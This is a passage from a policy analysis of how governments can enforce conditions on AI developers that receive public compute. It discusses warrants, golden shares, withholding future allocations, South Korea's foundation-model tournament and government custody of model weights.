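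The public gets a fairly small part of that value. Suppose a startup receives compute worth £2 million, and an outside investor then offers £20 million for a tenth of it. The fund can take the outsider's place only by paying the same £20 million. It does learn of the deal early and get a chance to keep out an investor it distrusts, which could matter for Cosine, a recipient that builds coding tools for defence. But the right gets more expensive to use as a company succeeds. Matching a round the size of Sarvam's in June 2026 would take roughly a third of the fund.

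The right concerns investment in the company, and the announcement mentions no veto over selling it, moving its research or transferring its weights. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks compute recipients to go through due diligence and obey the law, including copyright law. In the fund's separate procurement scheme, suppliers keep their intellectual property. These terms appeal to founders but give the state little leverage over a company that later changes its plans.

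### Intel's shares and the American demands

In the largest recent exchange of conditions for shares, Intel agreed in August 2025 to issue the US government about 433 million new shares, just under 10 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for defence, all of which the government had already promised Intel. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so on the first day its shares were worth almost $1.9 billion more than it had paid.

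In return, the government gave up the remaining project milestones and several conditions. According to Intel's announcement, the deal removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to $2.2 billion of grants it had already received. The profit-sharing terms required a company that did much better than its own forecasts to hand over part of the excess, up to 75 per cent of its award. Some limits stayed, including those on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries.

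The trade was a good investment, but it weakened the government's influence over Intel. The government received a 10 per cent stake without a board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That gives it less influence over a factory's schedule than a funder that can withhold the next payment would have.

Nitzberg (2026), in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*, reported in July that Commerce planned to require equity from seven other companies before they could receive federal funding for technology development. This sequence is better than India's because companies must agree to the condition before they get the money.

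Stakes in the leading AI laboratories would be much harder to get this way. Intel wanted $8.9 billion that the government was holding. If a laboratory worth $500 billion received public compute worth $50 million, the state would be owed only 0.01 per cent of its shares at market value. A larger stake would require a cash purchase, a much bigger package of support or political pressure.

### What a 1 per cent holder can do

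If the state holds a small stake, it profits from a breach along with the other shareholders. In the running example, a 1 per cent stake would give the state $2 million of the $200 million gained by keeping the model secret and leave the other shareholders $198 million. That lowers G, the gain from the breach, by only 1 per cent. A 10 per cent stake would still leave them $180 million, and the state would stand to make $20 million by overlooking the breach. A revenue share has the same flaw, since a state that receives 3 per cent of sales also receives 3 per cent of any forbidden sales.

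A small holder also lacks the votes to stop it. In India, a shareholder needs a tenth of the voting capital to call a general meeting alone, and more than a quarter to be sure of blocking a major change such as rewriting the company's constitution. HCLTech's 10.46 per cent of Sarvam just passes the lower threshold, if all its shares carry votes, but the state's expected 1 or 2 per cent is far below it.

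Supporters of state shareholding can fairly answer that investors can get more than votes. Venture capital funds with modest stakes routinely negotiate a right to information and a veto over a sale of the company. A state could ask for the same rights when it provides the compute, and would then not need a large stake.

### Special shares

A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder a veto over listed decisions and usually no claim on profits. The US government received one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent for decisions such as moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad. According to The Wall Street Journal, the government used this power within months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick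 said the government would not allow it.

For an AI developer, the list could include a sale of the company, a move abroad, and any exclusive licence or transfer of the weights. A special share would have suited Unbabel, which won European compute before an American company bought it. The share gives the state no financial interest in the outcome, so the state has no reason to welcome a profitable breach.

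A veto works on decisions that a company has to take openly, such as U.S. Steel idling a plant or an AI developer selling itself. But an engineer can copy a file of model weights without a board vote. European governments also have to draft shares that carry a veto carefully. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA as a restriction on the free movement of capital. A year earlier it had upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies, because the government could object only on stated grounds and within strict deadlines, and the companies could challenge its objections in court.

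### A breach-triggered warrant with numbers

Warrants can make a breach expensive without requiring the developer to have cash. Suppose a developer has 80 million shares and is worth $1 billion, or $12.50 a share, if it publishes its model as promised. Keeping the model secret would add $200 million to its value and raise the share price to $15. When the state awarded the compute, it took a warrant that lets it buy 20 million new shares at one cent each if the developer misses the publication deadline.

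If the state exercises the warrant, it pays $200,000 and owns a fifth of the company. The $1.2 billion is now spread over 100 million shares, so each is worth about $12. The original shareholders would have had $12.50 a share by keeping the promise, so the breach has cost them money.

The margin is small, and it disappears if the state might miss the breach or choose not to act on it. The next table shows how large the warrant must be to allow for that possibility.

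| State's share of the company after exercise | What the other shareholders have left | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $960 million | More than 83% |
| 40% | $720 million | More than 42% |
| 70% | $360 million | More than 24% |

They would have had $1 billion by complying. A 40 per cent warrant therefore deters about as well as repaying ten times a $50 million grant, and it doesn't bankrupt the company. If the company and the gain from the breach both grow tenfold, repaying the grant hardly matters, but the percentages in the table stay the same. This makes a warrant one of the few sanctions that could still deter a startup after it becomes a well-resourced developer, provided the startup signed while it was small.

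The US Energy Department used a warrant in this way when it lent Tesla $465 million in 2010. The warrant covered about 3 million shares, and the department could start to exercise it in 2018 if Tesla still owed the money. Tesla repaid the whole loan in May 2013, nine years early, and the warrant lapsed. The shares were trading at around $90 and the exercise price was about $7.50, so the department gave up a paper gain of roughly $250 million. Tesla had just raised new money and may have repaid early even without the warrant. A warrant of this kind earns the state nothing if the company changes its behaviour as intended, so officials who also want a profit for taxpayers need ordinary shares as well.

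The Intel deal also includes a warrant. For five years the government can buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Using the warrant would transfer about $4.8 billion to the government at a share price of $40, and nothing at $20. Intel is most likely to sell the business when the company is doing badly, which is also when the warrant costs it least. A nominal purchase price, such as one cent a share, avoids this problem.

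Courts might treat a large warrant as a penalty, though British law looks fairly favourable to enforcing one. In *Cavendish v Makdessi*, the Supreme Court upheld a clause that let the buyer purchase Makdessi's remaining shares cheaply after his breach. Investors may be harder to persuade, because a warrant for 40 per cent of a company would worry anyone thinking of buying into it. The trigger therefore has to be a clear event that can't happen by accident, and the developer needs time to correct a mistake.

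A warrant also depends on the gain from a breach staying inside the company. If the founders pass the weights to another business that they own, the profits go there and the original company's shares lose their value. The contract can allow the state to exercise the warrant after such a transfer, but by the time the state finds out, its right to buy 40 per cent of the company may be worth little.

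## Withholding future compute

The state can refuse a developer's next allocation by keeping its own compute, whereas a warrant or repayment clause requires it to claim something from a developer that may resist or have nothing left to take. To refuse, the state doesn't need to prove a loss or price a GPU hour. It usually doesn't need a court either, because developers have no right to an allocation that the state hasn't promised them. In the deterrence test, refusal relies on V, the value of future access, and on the hope that officials will refuse an application more readily than they would start a lawsuit, which would raise q.

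### Agreements that enforce themselves

The theory comes from economics. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) considered agreements in which no outsider decides whether there has been a violation or imposes a penalty. Each party leaves if and only if it gains more by leaving now than it expects to gain by staying, with future gains discounted because they come later.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what stops a company from promising high quality and delivering low quality when customers can't tell before they buy. They assumed that cheated customers tell everyone else, and that nobody trusts the company again. Even then, if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the company loses nothing by cheating, because it earns nothing extra on future sales. It stays honest only if customers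 pay a premium that, over all its future sales, is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

With public compute, the subsidy serves as the premium. A state that rents out chips at the market price has little leverage over a developer that can rent the same chips elsewhere. If the state charges a tenth of the market price for $10 million worth of compute, exclusion costs the developer up to $9 million a round. The state therefore has to keep offering the developer a better deal than anyone else for as long as it wants it to comply with the condition.

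Klein and Leffler also assumed that a company caught cheating can't start again under a new name. A state would have to ensure this by checking who owns and runs each applicant. It would also have to tell its other agencies about any breach because, unlike the customers in the model, they don't learn of it automatically.

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies informal agreements that the parties keep because they value their future relationship. These agreements can depend on things that both parties can see but couldn't prove in court, or that would cost too much to specify in advance. Officials who think a developer's safety tests were superficial might lose a lawsuit over the word "adequate", but they can still give the next allocation to someone else. However, they could also use this freedom to punish a developer for criticising the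 minister.

In one of their results, even a mediocre fallback can rule out any worthwhile relational contract, because a party that breaks its word can use the fallback instead. Both sides must also value the relationship enough to keep their word. If developers expect the next budget to cancel the programme, or the next allocation to go to a political favourite, they have little reason to comply.

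### What continued access is worth

Suppose each round of public compute is worth v to a developer, after subtracting what it could get elsewhere and the cost of applying. Let d be the discount factor, which is what a dollar in the next round is worth today. If the rounds continue indefinitely, future access is worth

V = dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d).

If the state punishes every breach, the threat of losing access deters any breach that gains the developer less than V. With v at $10 million, d at 0.9 and no fixed last round, V is $90 million. If only three rounds remain, V is $9 million + $8.1 million + $7.29 million, or about $24 million. The next table shows how V falls as the end approaches.

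| Rounds still to come | Value of future access (V) | Largest gain deterred if the state punishes one breach in four |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| 10 | $58.6 million | $14.7 million |
| 5 | $36.9 million | $9.2 million |
| 3 | $24.4 million | $6.1 million |
| 1 | $9 million | $2.3 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The V column also gives the cost of a temporary exclusion. A developer excluded for three rounds of an endless programme loses $24.4 million, compared with $90 million if the exclusion is permanent.

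In the running example, the developer gains $200 million by keeping its model secret. If it could otherwise count on an annual allocation that saved it $50 million, permanent exclusion would cost it $450 million. That would deter the breach if the state punished more than 44 per cent of breaches. A three-year exclusion would cost about $122 million, too little to deter the breach even if punishment were certain.

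These figures all assume that a well-behaved developer always gets the next allocation, which competitive programmes can't promise. If such a developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning each round, and drops out for good when it loses, the $90 million falls to about $26 million.

### The problem with a known final round

After the final round the state has nothing left to withhold, so a developer that cares only about money will break any condition that costs it money. A known end date can also undermine the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three rounds, and the state provides compute only if it expects the developer to comply afterwards. It can foresee a breach after the third round, so it won't provide that round. The developer then has nothing to lose after the second round and will breach then. The state can foresee this too, so it won't provide the second round. By the same reasoning,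 which game theorists call backward induction, it won't provide the first round either.

Real programmes are unlikely to unravel so completely. A government may provide the final round anyway because it wants a domestic AI industry, and developers then have a reason to comply until they receive it. Leaving the end date open also helps, because then neither side knows which round will be the last. But conditions on later conduct often outlast the programme. If a programme closes after three years, the government can't use the promise of more compute to enforce a ten-year ban on transferring model weights for its full term.

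### Tranches, reserved compute and exclusion lists

A state can make more of its compute depend on compliance by dividing an allocation into tranches. If it provides $50 million of compute in five equal tranches, a developer that turns auditors away after the first loses $40 million. After the fourth it loses $10 million, and after the fifth it loses nothing. Tranches therefore suit duties that apply during training, such as keeping records or testing early versions of the model. They can also help enforce a duty to publish if the state holds back the last tranche for work the developer will want to do afterwards. The EU could have used Tilde's second allocation on LUMI this way.

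The state could instead reserve a second allocation and release it only when the developer has met the later conditions. This works like the escrow described earlier, but the state puts up compute instead of the developer putting up cash, so a startup can afford it. An independent body could decide whether to release the compute, which would protect the developer if a new government lost interest.

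The delay reduces the reward's value. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, $10 million of compute in three years is worth about $7.3 million now. Chips also become outdated, so the agreement should reserve a value in dollars rather than hours on a particular machine. The state can then let others use its chips in the meantime.

Exclusion lists can bar a company from other programmes too. In the United States, an agency can suspend a company while it investigates, or debar it, usually for up to three years. The grounds for debarment include violating a public agreement seriously enough to affect the integrity of a programme, for example by wilfully failing to perform. The government publishes the names in an online database, and one agency's exclusion generally applies to new awards across the executive branch. The rules for grants also cover subsidies and donation agreements, so they would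 probably cover free compute.

Debarment costs a developer far more if it also sells to the government. Suppose a developer gains $10 million a year from public compute and $50 million a year in profit from federal contracts. Losing both for three years would cost it about $146 million, compared with $24 million for the compute alone. The real loss would probably be smaller, because agencies can usually let existing contracts continue.

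Debarment is slower than turning down an application. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and officials may debar it only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A company that has replaced the managers responsible for the misconduct may persuade officials that it is now reliable. An agency can't safely avoid this procedure by quietly rejecting all of the company's bids. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), officials had denied a company contracts because they doubted its integrity, and a federal appeals court held that they should have told it of the charges.

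Permanent bans would deter more than temporary ones, but a developer that can never regain access has no reason to keep its remaining promises. It is usually better to readmit a developer once it has corrected the breach, for instance by publishing the weights it withheld.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea has threatened to withdraw support from some of its largest technology companies. Its Independent AI Foundation Model project, announced in June 2025, is meant to produce models that Korean organisations can train, change and run without depending on a foreign developer. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.

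The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The remaining teams would receive the eliminated team's resources, and the last two would have support through 2027. In The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), the ministry praised the five consortia for seeking to build models "from scratch" and for proposing open-source terms that allowed commercial use.

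For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and gave them to the other three teams. Naver, which runs one of the country's main internet portals, therefore supplied public compute in that round rather than receiving it. According to Kan and colleagues, Naver did receive about $2 million to buy data, as well as a share in data that the state had bought for about $45 million.

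### How outsiders found the Qwen encoder

Naver (2025) released two models under the project on 29 December. Within about a week, outside developers had compared the larger model's vision encoder with that of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that the language model can process. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that the two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent, where identical weights would score 100.

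Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder. It argued that it had built the language model, the "brain", entirely by itself, and that the encoder was more like an optic nerve. It also said it had its own vision technology.

A few days earlier, someone had accused Upstage of copying from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. At a public session on 2 January, Upstage showed its training logs and saved versions of the model from different stages of training. The accuser apologised. Outsiders' comparisons can therefore produce false alarms, which a developer with good records can answer quickly.

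At a briefing on 15 January, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, the ministry explained why it had excluded Naver. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had used an existing model's weights, without updating them, in its video and audio encoders, and had stated this explicitly in its technical report.

Naver's published reports support only part of this. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team wrote that it had kept a pretrained audio encoder frozen, so training did not change its weights. But the team also wrote that it had trained the vision encoder further, and in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) it wrote that the larger model's vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training".

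The difference probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for Naver. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry required teams to reset the weights completely and retrain them on data they had secured themselves. A team that starts from Alibaba's weights and adjusts them also fails this requirement.

This breach was unusually easy to detect. The condition concerned how Naver had built its model, so much of the evidence was in the weights, which the company published as part of the project. Outsiders checked the weights without any request from the ministry. A developer that secretly sells a copy of its weights three years later leaves no such evidence, because copying a model doesn't change it. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a state could detect breaches of conditions on later conduct.

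### Exclusion and the offer of a fresh start

The first evaluation gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user tests. LG AI Research scored highest with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and NC AI came last. Naver had passed the benchmark evaluation, according to DigitalToday, and would have advanced on scores alone, but the ministry disqualified it 17 days after Naver released its models. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it had to look for a replacement.

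Officials were willing to exclude Naver, a prominent company, and did so without going to court. Teams had ten days to object. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the ministry disregarded an explanation that Naver sent after the controversy began, because the evaluation was already under way. But the ministry had relatively little to lose by excluding Naver, since it still had three strong teams and several possible replacements.

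Naver could reasonably have complained that the rule was unclear. Kan and colleagues write that the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that even auxiliary components had to start from newly initialised weights. The ministry replied that its guidelines and information sessions had explained the requirement and that Naver had never asked about it. It then promised more detailed criteria, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. The ministry risked punishing an honest misreading by acting in days, when a court might have taken years to settle whether the original rule was clear enough.

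The ministry also made the exclusion short by opening the vacant place to eliminated teams as well as newcomers, and it promised not to count first-round results against any team that reapplied. The team it chose would get the same project length, chips and data as the others. Naver would still have needed a model that met the condition, so the offer gave it a reason to replace the encoders. But if Naver had won the place, the exclusion would have meant little more than a late start and some embarrassment.

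Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply. NC AI also declined, as did Kakao, another large internet company, which had missed the original selection. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that companies saw little benefit in diverting staff and resources to a contest against teams with a head start. Some in the industry thought smaller firms might still apply, because they rarely get government support to use advanced chips. Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 staff and $17 million in funding, took the place. The theory predicts both Motif's interest and Naver's lack of it, since V is larger for a company with few chips of its own.

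### The August 2026 round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark, and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry rated it lower on usability and practical application. The outside experts also checked all four teams against a minimum standard of originality (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*), and nothing public suggests that Motif failed.

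A team can therefore follow the rules, top the main benchmark and still lose its support, which reduces the reward for compliance. Suppose five equally good teams face three cuts that leave four, then three, then two. Each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first cut, 60 per cent of surviving the first two and 40 per cent of surviving all three. If the round after each cut is worth $10 million and d is 0.9, future access is worth about $15 million at the start, compared with $24 million if honest teams always advanced.

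The ministry partly offsets this by raising support for the remaining teams from about 768 B200 chips, a newer Nvidia model than the H100, to about 1,000. These figures are apparently per team, since Kan and colleagues report that Motif alone had 768.

Eliminating a team also ends the state's leverage over it. Kan and colleagues now think that Motif may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. They had heard that reviewers worried about its technology going abroad through foreign investors, so eliminating Motif may have encouraged the outcome the reviewers feared.

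The remaining teams are approaching the final round. The ministry had intended to choose the last two by the end of 2026, but 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, reports that it will now do so in early 2027. In August the ministry had not yet decided whether the project would continue after the final round, and it was considering a separate programme for more advanced models. If the finalists expect to compete for places in that programme, they will have a reason to keep their promises after the current project ends.

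### Naver's next state project

On 3 September 2026, less than eight months after excluding Naver, the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop AI for cybersecurity. The consortium beat a rival led by SK Telecom, which had survived both rounds of the tournament. One of the winning consortium's two models will be based on HyperCLOVA X, the model family at the centre of the January dispute.

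The ministry may have had good reasons, since the cybersecurity project was a separate competition and Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) had presented the company's own new vision encoder in June. Losing its place may have prompted Naver to build the encoder, although the company had claimed in January that it already had an alternative. Even so, the exclusion did not carry over to another project in the same ministry. A three-year debarment would have kept Naver out until January 2029, a harsh penalty for breaking a disputed rule.

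It isn't clear that a longer exclusion would have deterred Naver either. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026), the state will provide up to 256 B200 chips for ten months, while Naver Cloud will contribute 4,000 of its own. The state's chips are about 6 per cent of the total, and Naver could replace their computing time by running its own chips for less than three weeks longer.

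## Keeping the trained model in government custody or on public hosting

Naver left the tournament with its models, staff and chips, so the ministry had little left to withhold from it. A state can withhold more if it also keeps the trained model. Under custody, the state or a public host holds the weights, and the developer has no unrestricted copy. A developer without a copy can't secretly sell the weights, so the state doesn't have to detect a sale or go to court to recover anything.

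Custody also lets a slow or timid government keep a condition in force, because the weights stay where they are until officials approve a release. The developer can still lobby for that approval. With repayment, by contrast, the developer keeps the gain from its breach if officials never demand the money.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out the largest training runs together, at facilities with extensive security controls. Developers would join partly to get access to scarce chips. A state that makes custody of the trained model a condition of an ordinary compute grant would be offering developers the same exchange on a smaller scale.

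### Weights that stay on the public cluster

The strictest arrangement, in which the weights never leave the public cluster, has to begin during training, because engineers normally log in remotely and download whatever their jobs produce. To prevent this, the host must block direct downloads, inspect outgoing files and cap the amount of data that can leave.

A host can make large models slow to smuggle out by capping outgoing data, because the weights are much larger than the text the model produces in a day. A model with 1 trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, while 1 billion tokens of output a day (a token is about four characters of text) comes to about 4 gigabytes. If the host capped outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, an engineer would need 200 days to smuggle out the weights, or 50 after compressing them to a quarter of their size. The cap protects small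 models poorly, since Tilde's 60-gigabyte model would take only six days.

After training, the host stores the weights encrypted and records who accesses them. The developer's customers send their requests to the cluster, so the developer can earn money without holding the model. Further training also takes place on the cluster, so the developer needs more public compute for every update. Once the developer has met its conditions, the host gives it a copy of the weights.

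Supercomputers are badly suited to serving a trained model, because they run research jobs from a queue and shut down for maintenance, while paying customers expect an answer at any hour. The state would probably need separate machines, but it could lease them instead of buying them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is leasing its Lux supercomputer and operating it itself, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*.

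### A copy on deposit

A milder arrangement lets the developer take the weights and serve and update the model as it likes, as long as it leaves a copy with the state or an independent agent. Software buyers have long had similar arrangements for source code, in which an agent holds the code and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product.

A deposit is most useful for enforcing a duty to publish. If the state has a copy of the model and a licence to publish, it can publish the model itself when the deadline passes. In the running example, the developer gains $200 million from secrecy. If that gain would have arrived evenly over four years and the state publishes after six months, the developer keeps only $25 million.

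The deposited file could be incomplete or out of date, so the agent needs to run the model, compare its answers with those of the developer's own service, and collect a new copy after each major update. The state can withhold the last tranche of compute until the developer makes the first deposit.

The US government already has a copy of a leading company's model, though the company provided it by agreement, not as a penalty or a condition of a grant. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories would share it. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from staff who had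 security clearances.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, has no connection to the wider internet. By August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

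The laboratory's copy of o3 has never been connected to OpenAI's own service, so the laboratory can keep using it without that connection. OpenAI trained the model on other machines, kept its own copy of the weights and went on selling access. The laboratory's copy therefore gives the government no control over what OpenAI does with o3 elsewhere, and the laboratory depends on the company for a newer model. Neither announcement gives the terms for copying, retraining or returning the weights.

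### The Energy Department's 2026 terms

The US Department of Energy has since written terms that come closer to a condition for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The terms appear in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of templates published in July for the parties to complete. The awards provide money rather than compute, but the terms would also suit a compute award.

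In the milestone version, the department pays for a model only after accepting it, so the government has a working model before it pays for that stage. The developer must also provide the model to scientists through the American Science Cloud, a government platform. When a developer and a national laboratory fine-tune a model, meaning they train an existing model further, they can choose who owns the resulting weights: the party that did the training, both parties jointly, or the developer, with the laboratory owning the architecture and training code.

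Owning the weights is different from having custody of them, because either party may have a copy regardless of who owns them. Under one of the template's deployment options, which comes closer to government custody, the department and its contractor deploy the model in the United States. The developer may also use the model, and only its promise prevents it from sharing the model with anyone other than support contractors bound to secrecy.

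The proprietary version of the data terms adds a sanction that relies on the government already having a copy of the data. The developer needs the department's approval to give non-public project data, defined broadly enough to include weights, to entities tied to countries such as China or Russia. For two years after the agreement ends, it also needs approval to give the data to other foreign-controlled entities. If it breaks either rule, the department can remove the markings that keep the delivered data confidential. The developer then loses the commercial value of secrecy without the department having to collect any money.

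Removing the protection is a strange remedy for a leak to China, since it allows the model to spread further. The template also exempts open-source releases from both rules, so a developer barred from giving its weights to a Chinese company could still publish them for anyone in China to use, subject to export law. Similar confidentiality terms for model data appear in an actual contract, Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, which covers the running of a physics laboratory near Chicago.

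### A public host that serves everyone

Public hosting means that a public body runs the model for outside users. The developer can train the model as usual and keep its own copy, as long as the host has another copy and the right to serve it. The host decides which version to run, so users can keep using a version that the developer has withdrawn. The developer can still update or release its own copy.

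Genesis-Science-1 is an open model for scientific research that the Department of Energy is developing with Arcee AI, an American company. The department announced it in August and plans to publish the weights (Department of Energy, 2026). The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for keeping a trained model in government custody. Laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, preserve one version for years, and work without depending permanently on an outside company's service.

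Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, a language model from two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer and published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in September 2025. According to the telecoms company Swisscom (2025), they released the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the code and documentation of the data. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

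Anyone can use Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs on donated computing time, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). CSCS is starting its own service for its users and Swiss academics, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, which describes a later version that also handles images and audio. The canton of Ticino runs its own copy to translate sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs one to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

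Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can train, update and serve a model, but weak evidence about controlling a reluctant developer, because its developers are themselves public institutions and chose to release the weights publicly. The project was also not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models, according to Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders.

Reflection AI, an American startup, has made a deal that looks more like an exchange of models for compute. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the company would give the Energy Department models to customise and would use the department's compute across Genesis projects. At the time, Reflection had not yet released a frontier model with open weights. MeriTalk's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* describes the deal as a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not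 binding. The government's access here also depends on an agreement, and there is no public sign that Reflection gave up its own copy of any model.

### The yearly cost of public hosting

A compute grant is a single expense, but a hosted model costs money for as long as people use it. A model with 400 billion weights, the size of Arcee's Trinity Large, takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight. It fits on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

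We assume that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, which is between the winning bid and the market price in India's programme. A server with eight H100s then costs about $210,000 a year. We also assume that each daily user receives 5,000 tokens a day, that peak traffic is three times the average, and that a server produces 5,000 tokens a second. Finally, we assume that the host keeps some spare servers and employs 20 people at $250,000 each.

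| Daily users | Servers | Chips per year | Chips and staff per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000, roughly the number of scientists at US national laboratories | 2 | $0.4 million | $5.4 million |
| 1 million | 40 | $8.4 million | $13.4 million |
| 20 million | 800 | $168 million | $173 million |

For a million users, this comes to about $13 per user per year. Over five years the total is $67 million, more than the $50 million grant in the running example.

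The largest uncertainty is how much people will use the model. An AI agent that works for hours can easily produce a hundred times as many tokens as a model answering a few questions. At that level of use, the chips to serve a million users would cost about $840 million, and a public host would have to charge fees or ration access. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the OpenAI model.

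### Two keys for one model

The state and the developer can also share custody, so that neither can release the model alone. The host encrypts the weights with a secret number, K, and splits K into two numbers, A for the state and B for the developer, with K = A + B. If A is random and the addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, neither number on its own reveals anything about K.

The encryption has to start during training, because otherwise the developer can keep an earlier saved version of the model. Serving the model is harder, since chips can't use encrypted weights. Some AI chips can run a model inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and can prove which software is running before the two sides supply their parts of the key. But in October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on such protections that requires physical access and equipment costing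 less than $1,000. A public host has physical access, so the developer still has to trust it to some extent.

When the state and the developer each hold part of the key to the model's weights, both must approve each update or release. If either loses its part, the weights can no longer be unlocked, so it is safer to give a third part to an independent body and let any two of the three unlock them. The developer would want a say in choosing that body, because the state and the third party could release the model without the developer's approval. No government appears to have used a split key for a subsidised model.

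The next table compares the four arrangements. It assumes that nobody steals the weights, that the state has the legal right to publish its copy, and that under public hosting the developer keeps a copy too.

| Breach | Weights stay on the cluster | Copy on deposit | Public hosting | Shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a buyer a private copy | Impossible | Easier to see if the copy surfaces | Easier to see if the copy surfaces | Impossible |
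| Refusing to publish the model | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Unaffected |
| Releasing the model before safety tests | Impossible | Unaffected | Unaffected | Impossible |
| Serving forbidden customers | Easier to see | Unaffected | Unaffected on the developer's own service | Easier to see |
| Training a similar model elsewhere | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Shared keys can help stop the developer from giving the model to others, but they don't help with a duty to publish, because the developer can refuse to supply its part. Deposits and public hosting secure public access but can't stop the developer from giving the model to someone else. A state therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about the developer withholding the model or spreading it.

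### Training the model again

The bottom row of the table shows the most serious weakness of custody. The developer's engineers still know how they built the model, and the company usually keeps its code and data. In the running example, the company could leave the first model with the state, spend $50 million on private compute to train another, and still come out $150 million ahead. A second attempt might cost less, because the engineers already know which experiments failed. Training a new model on the hosted model's answers could be cheaper still.

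A well-resourced developer can get around custody by retraining the model elsewhere, which costs about as much as repaying the grant. Custody still has one advantage over repayment, because the developer bears this cost whether or not the state notices what it is doing. The developer also loses the months that retraining takes. A startup that can't raise $50 million can't retrain the model, at least until it grows.

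Custody works much better when the state also supplies data that the developer can't get elsewhere. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on tapes away from any accessible network. A company could not rebuild a model trained on those records, however many chips it owned. Health or tax records could serve the same purpose in a civilian programme if the developer's staff used them only on the public cluster.

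### Open release cannot be undone

Publishing a model's weights ends all custody of them, because removing the file from the original site doesn't remove other people's copies. The Apache 2.0 licence is also irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. If testers later find that Apertus can do something dangerous, its developers can fix the next version and warn users, but they can't recall the current one.

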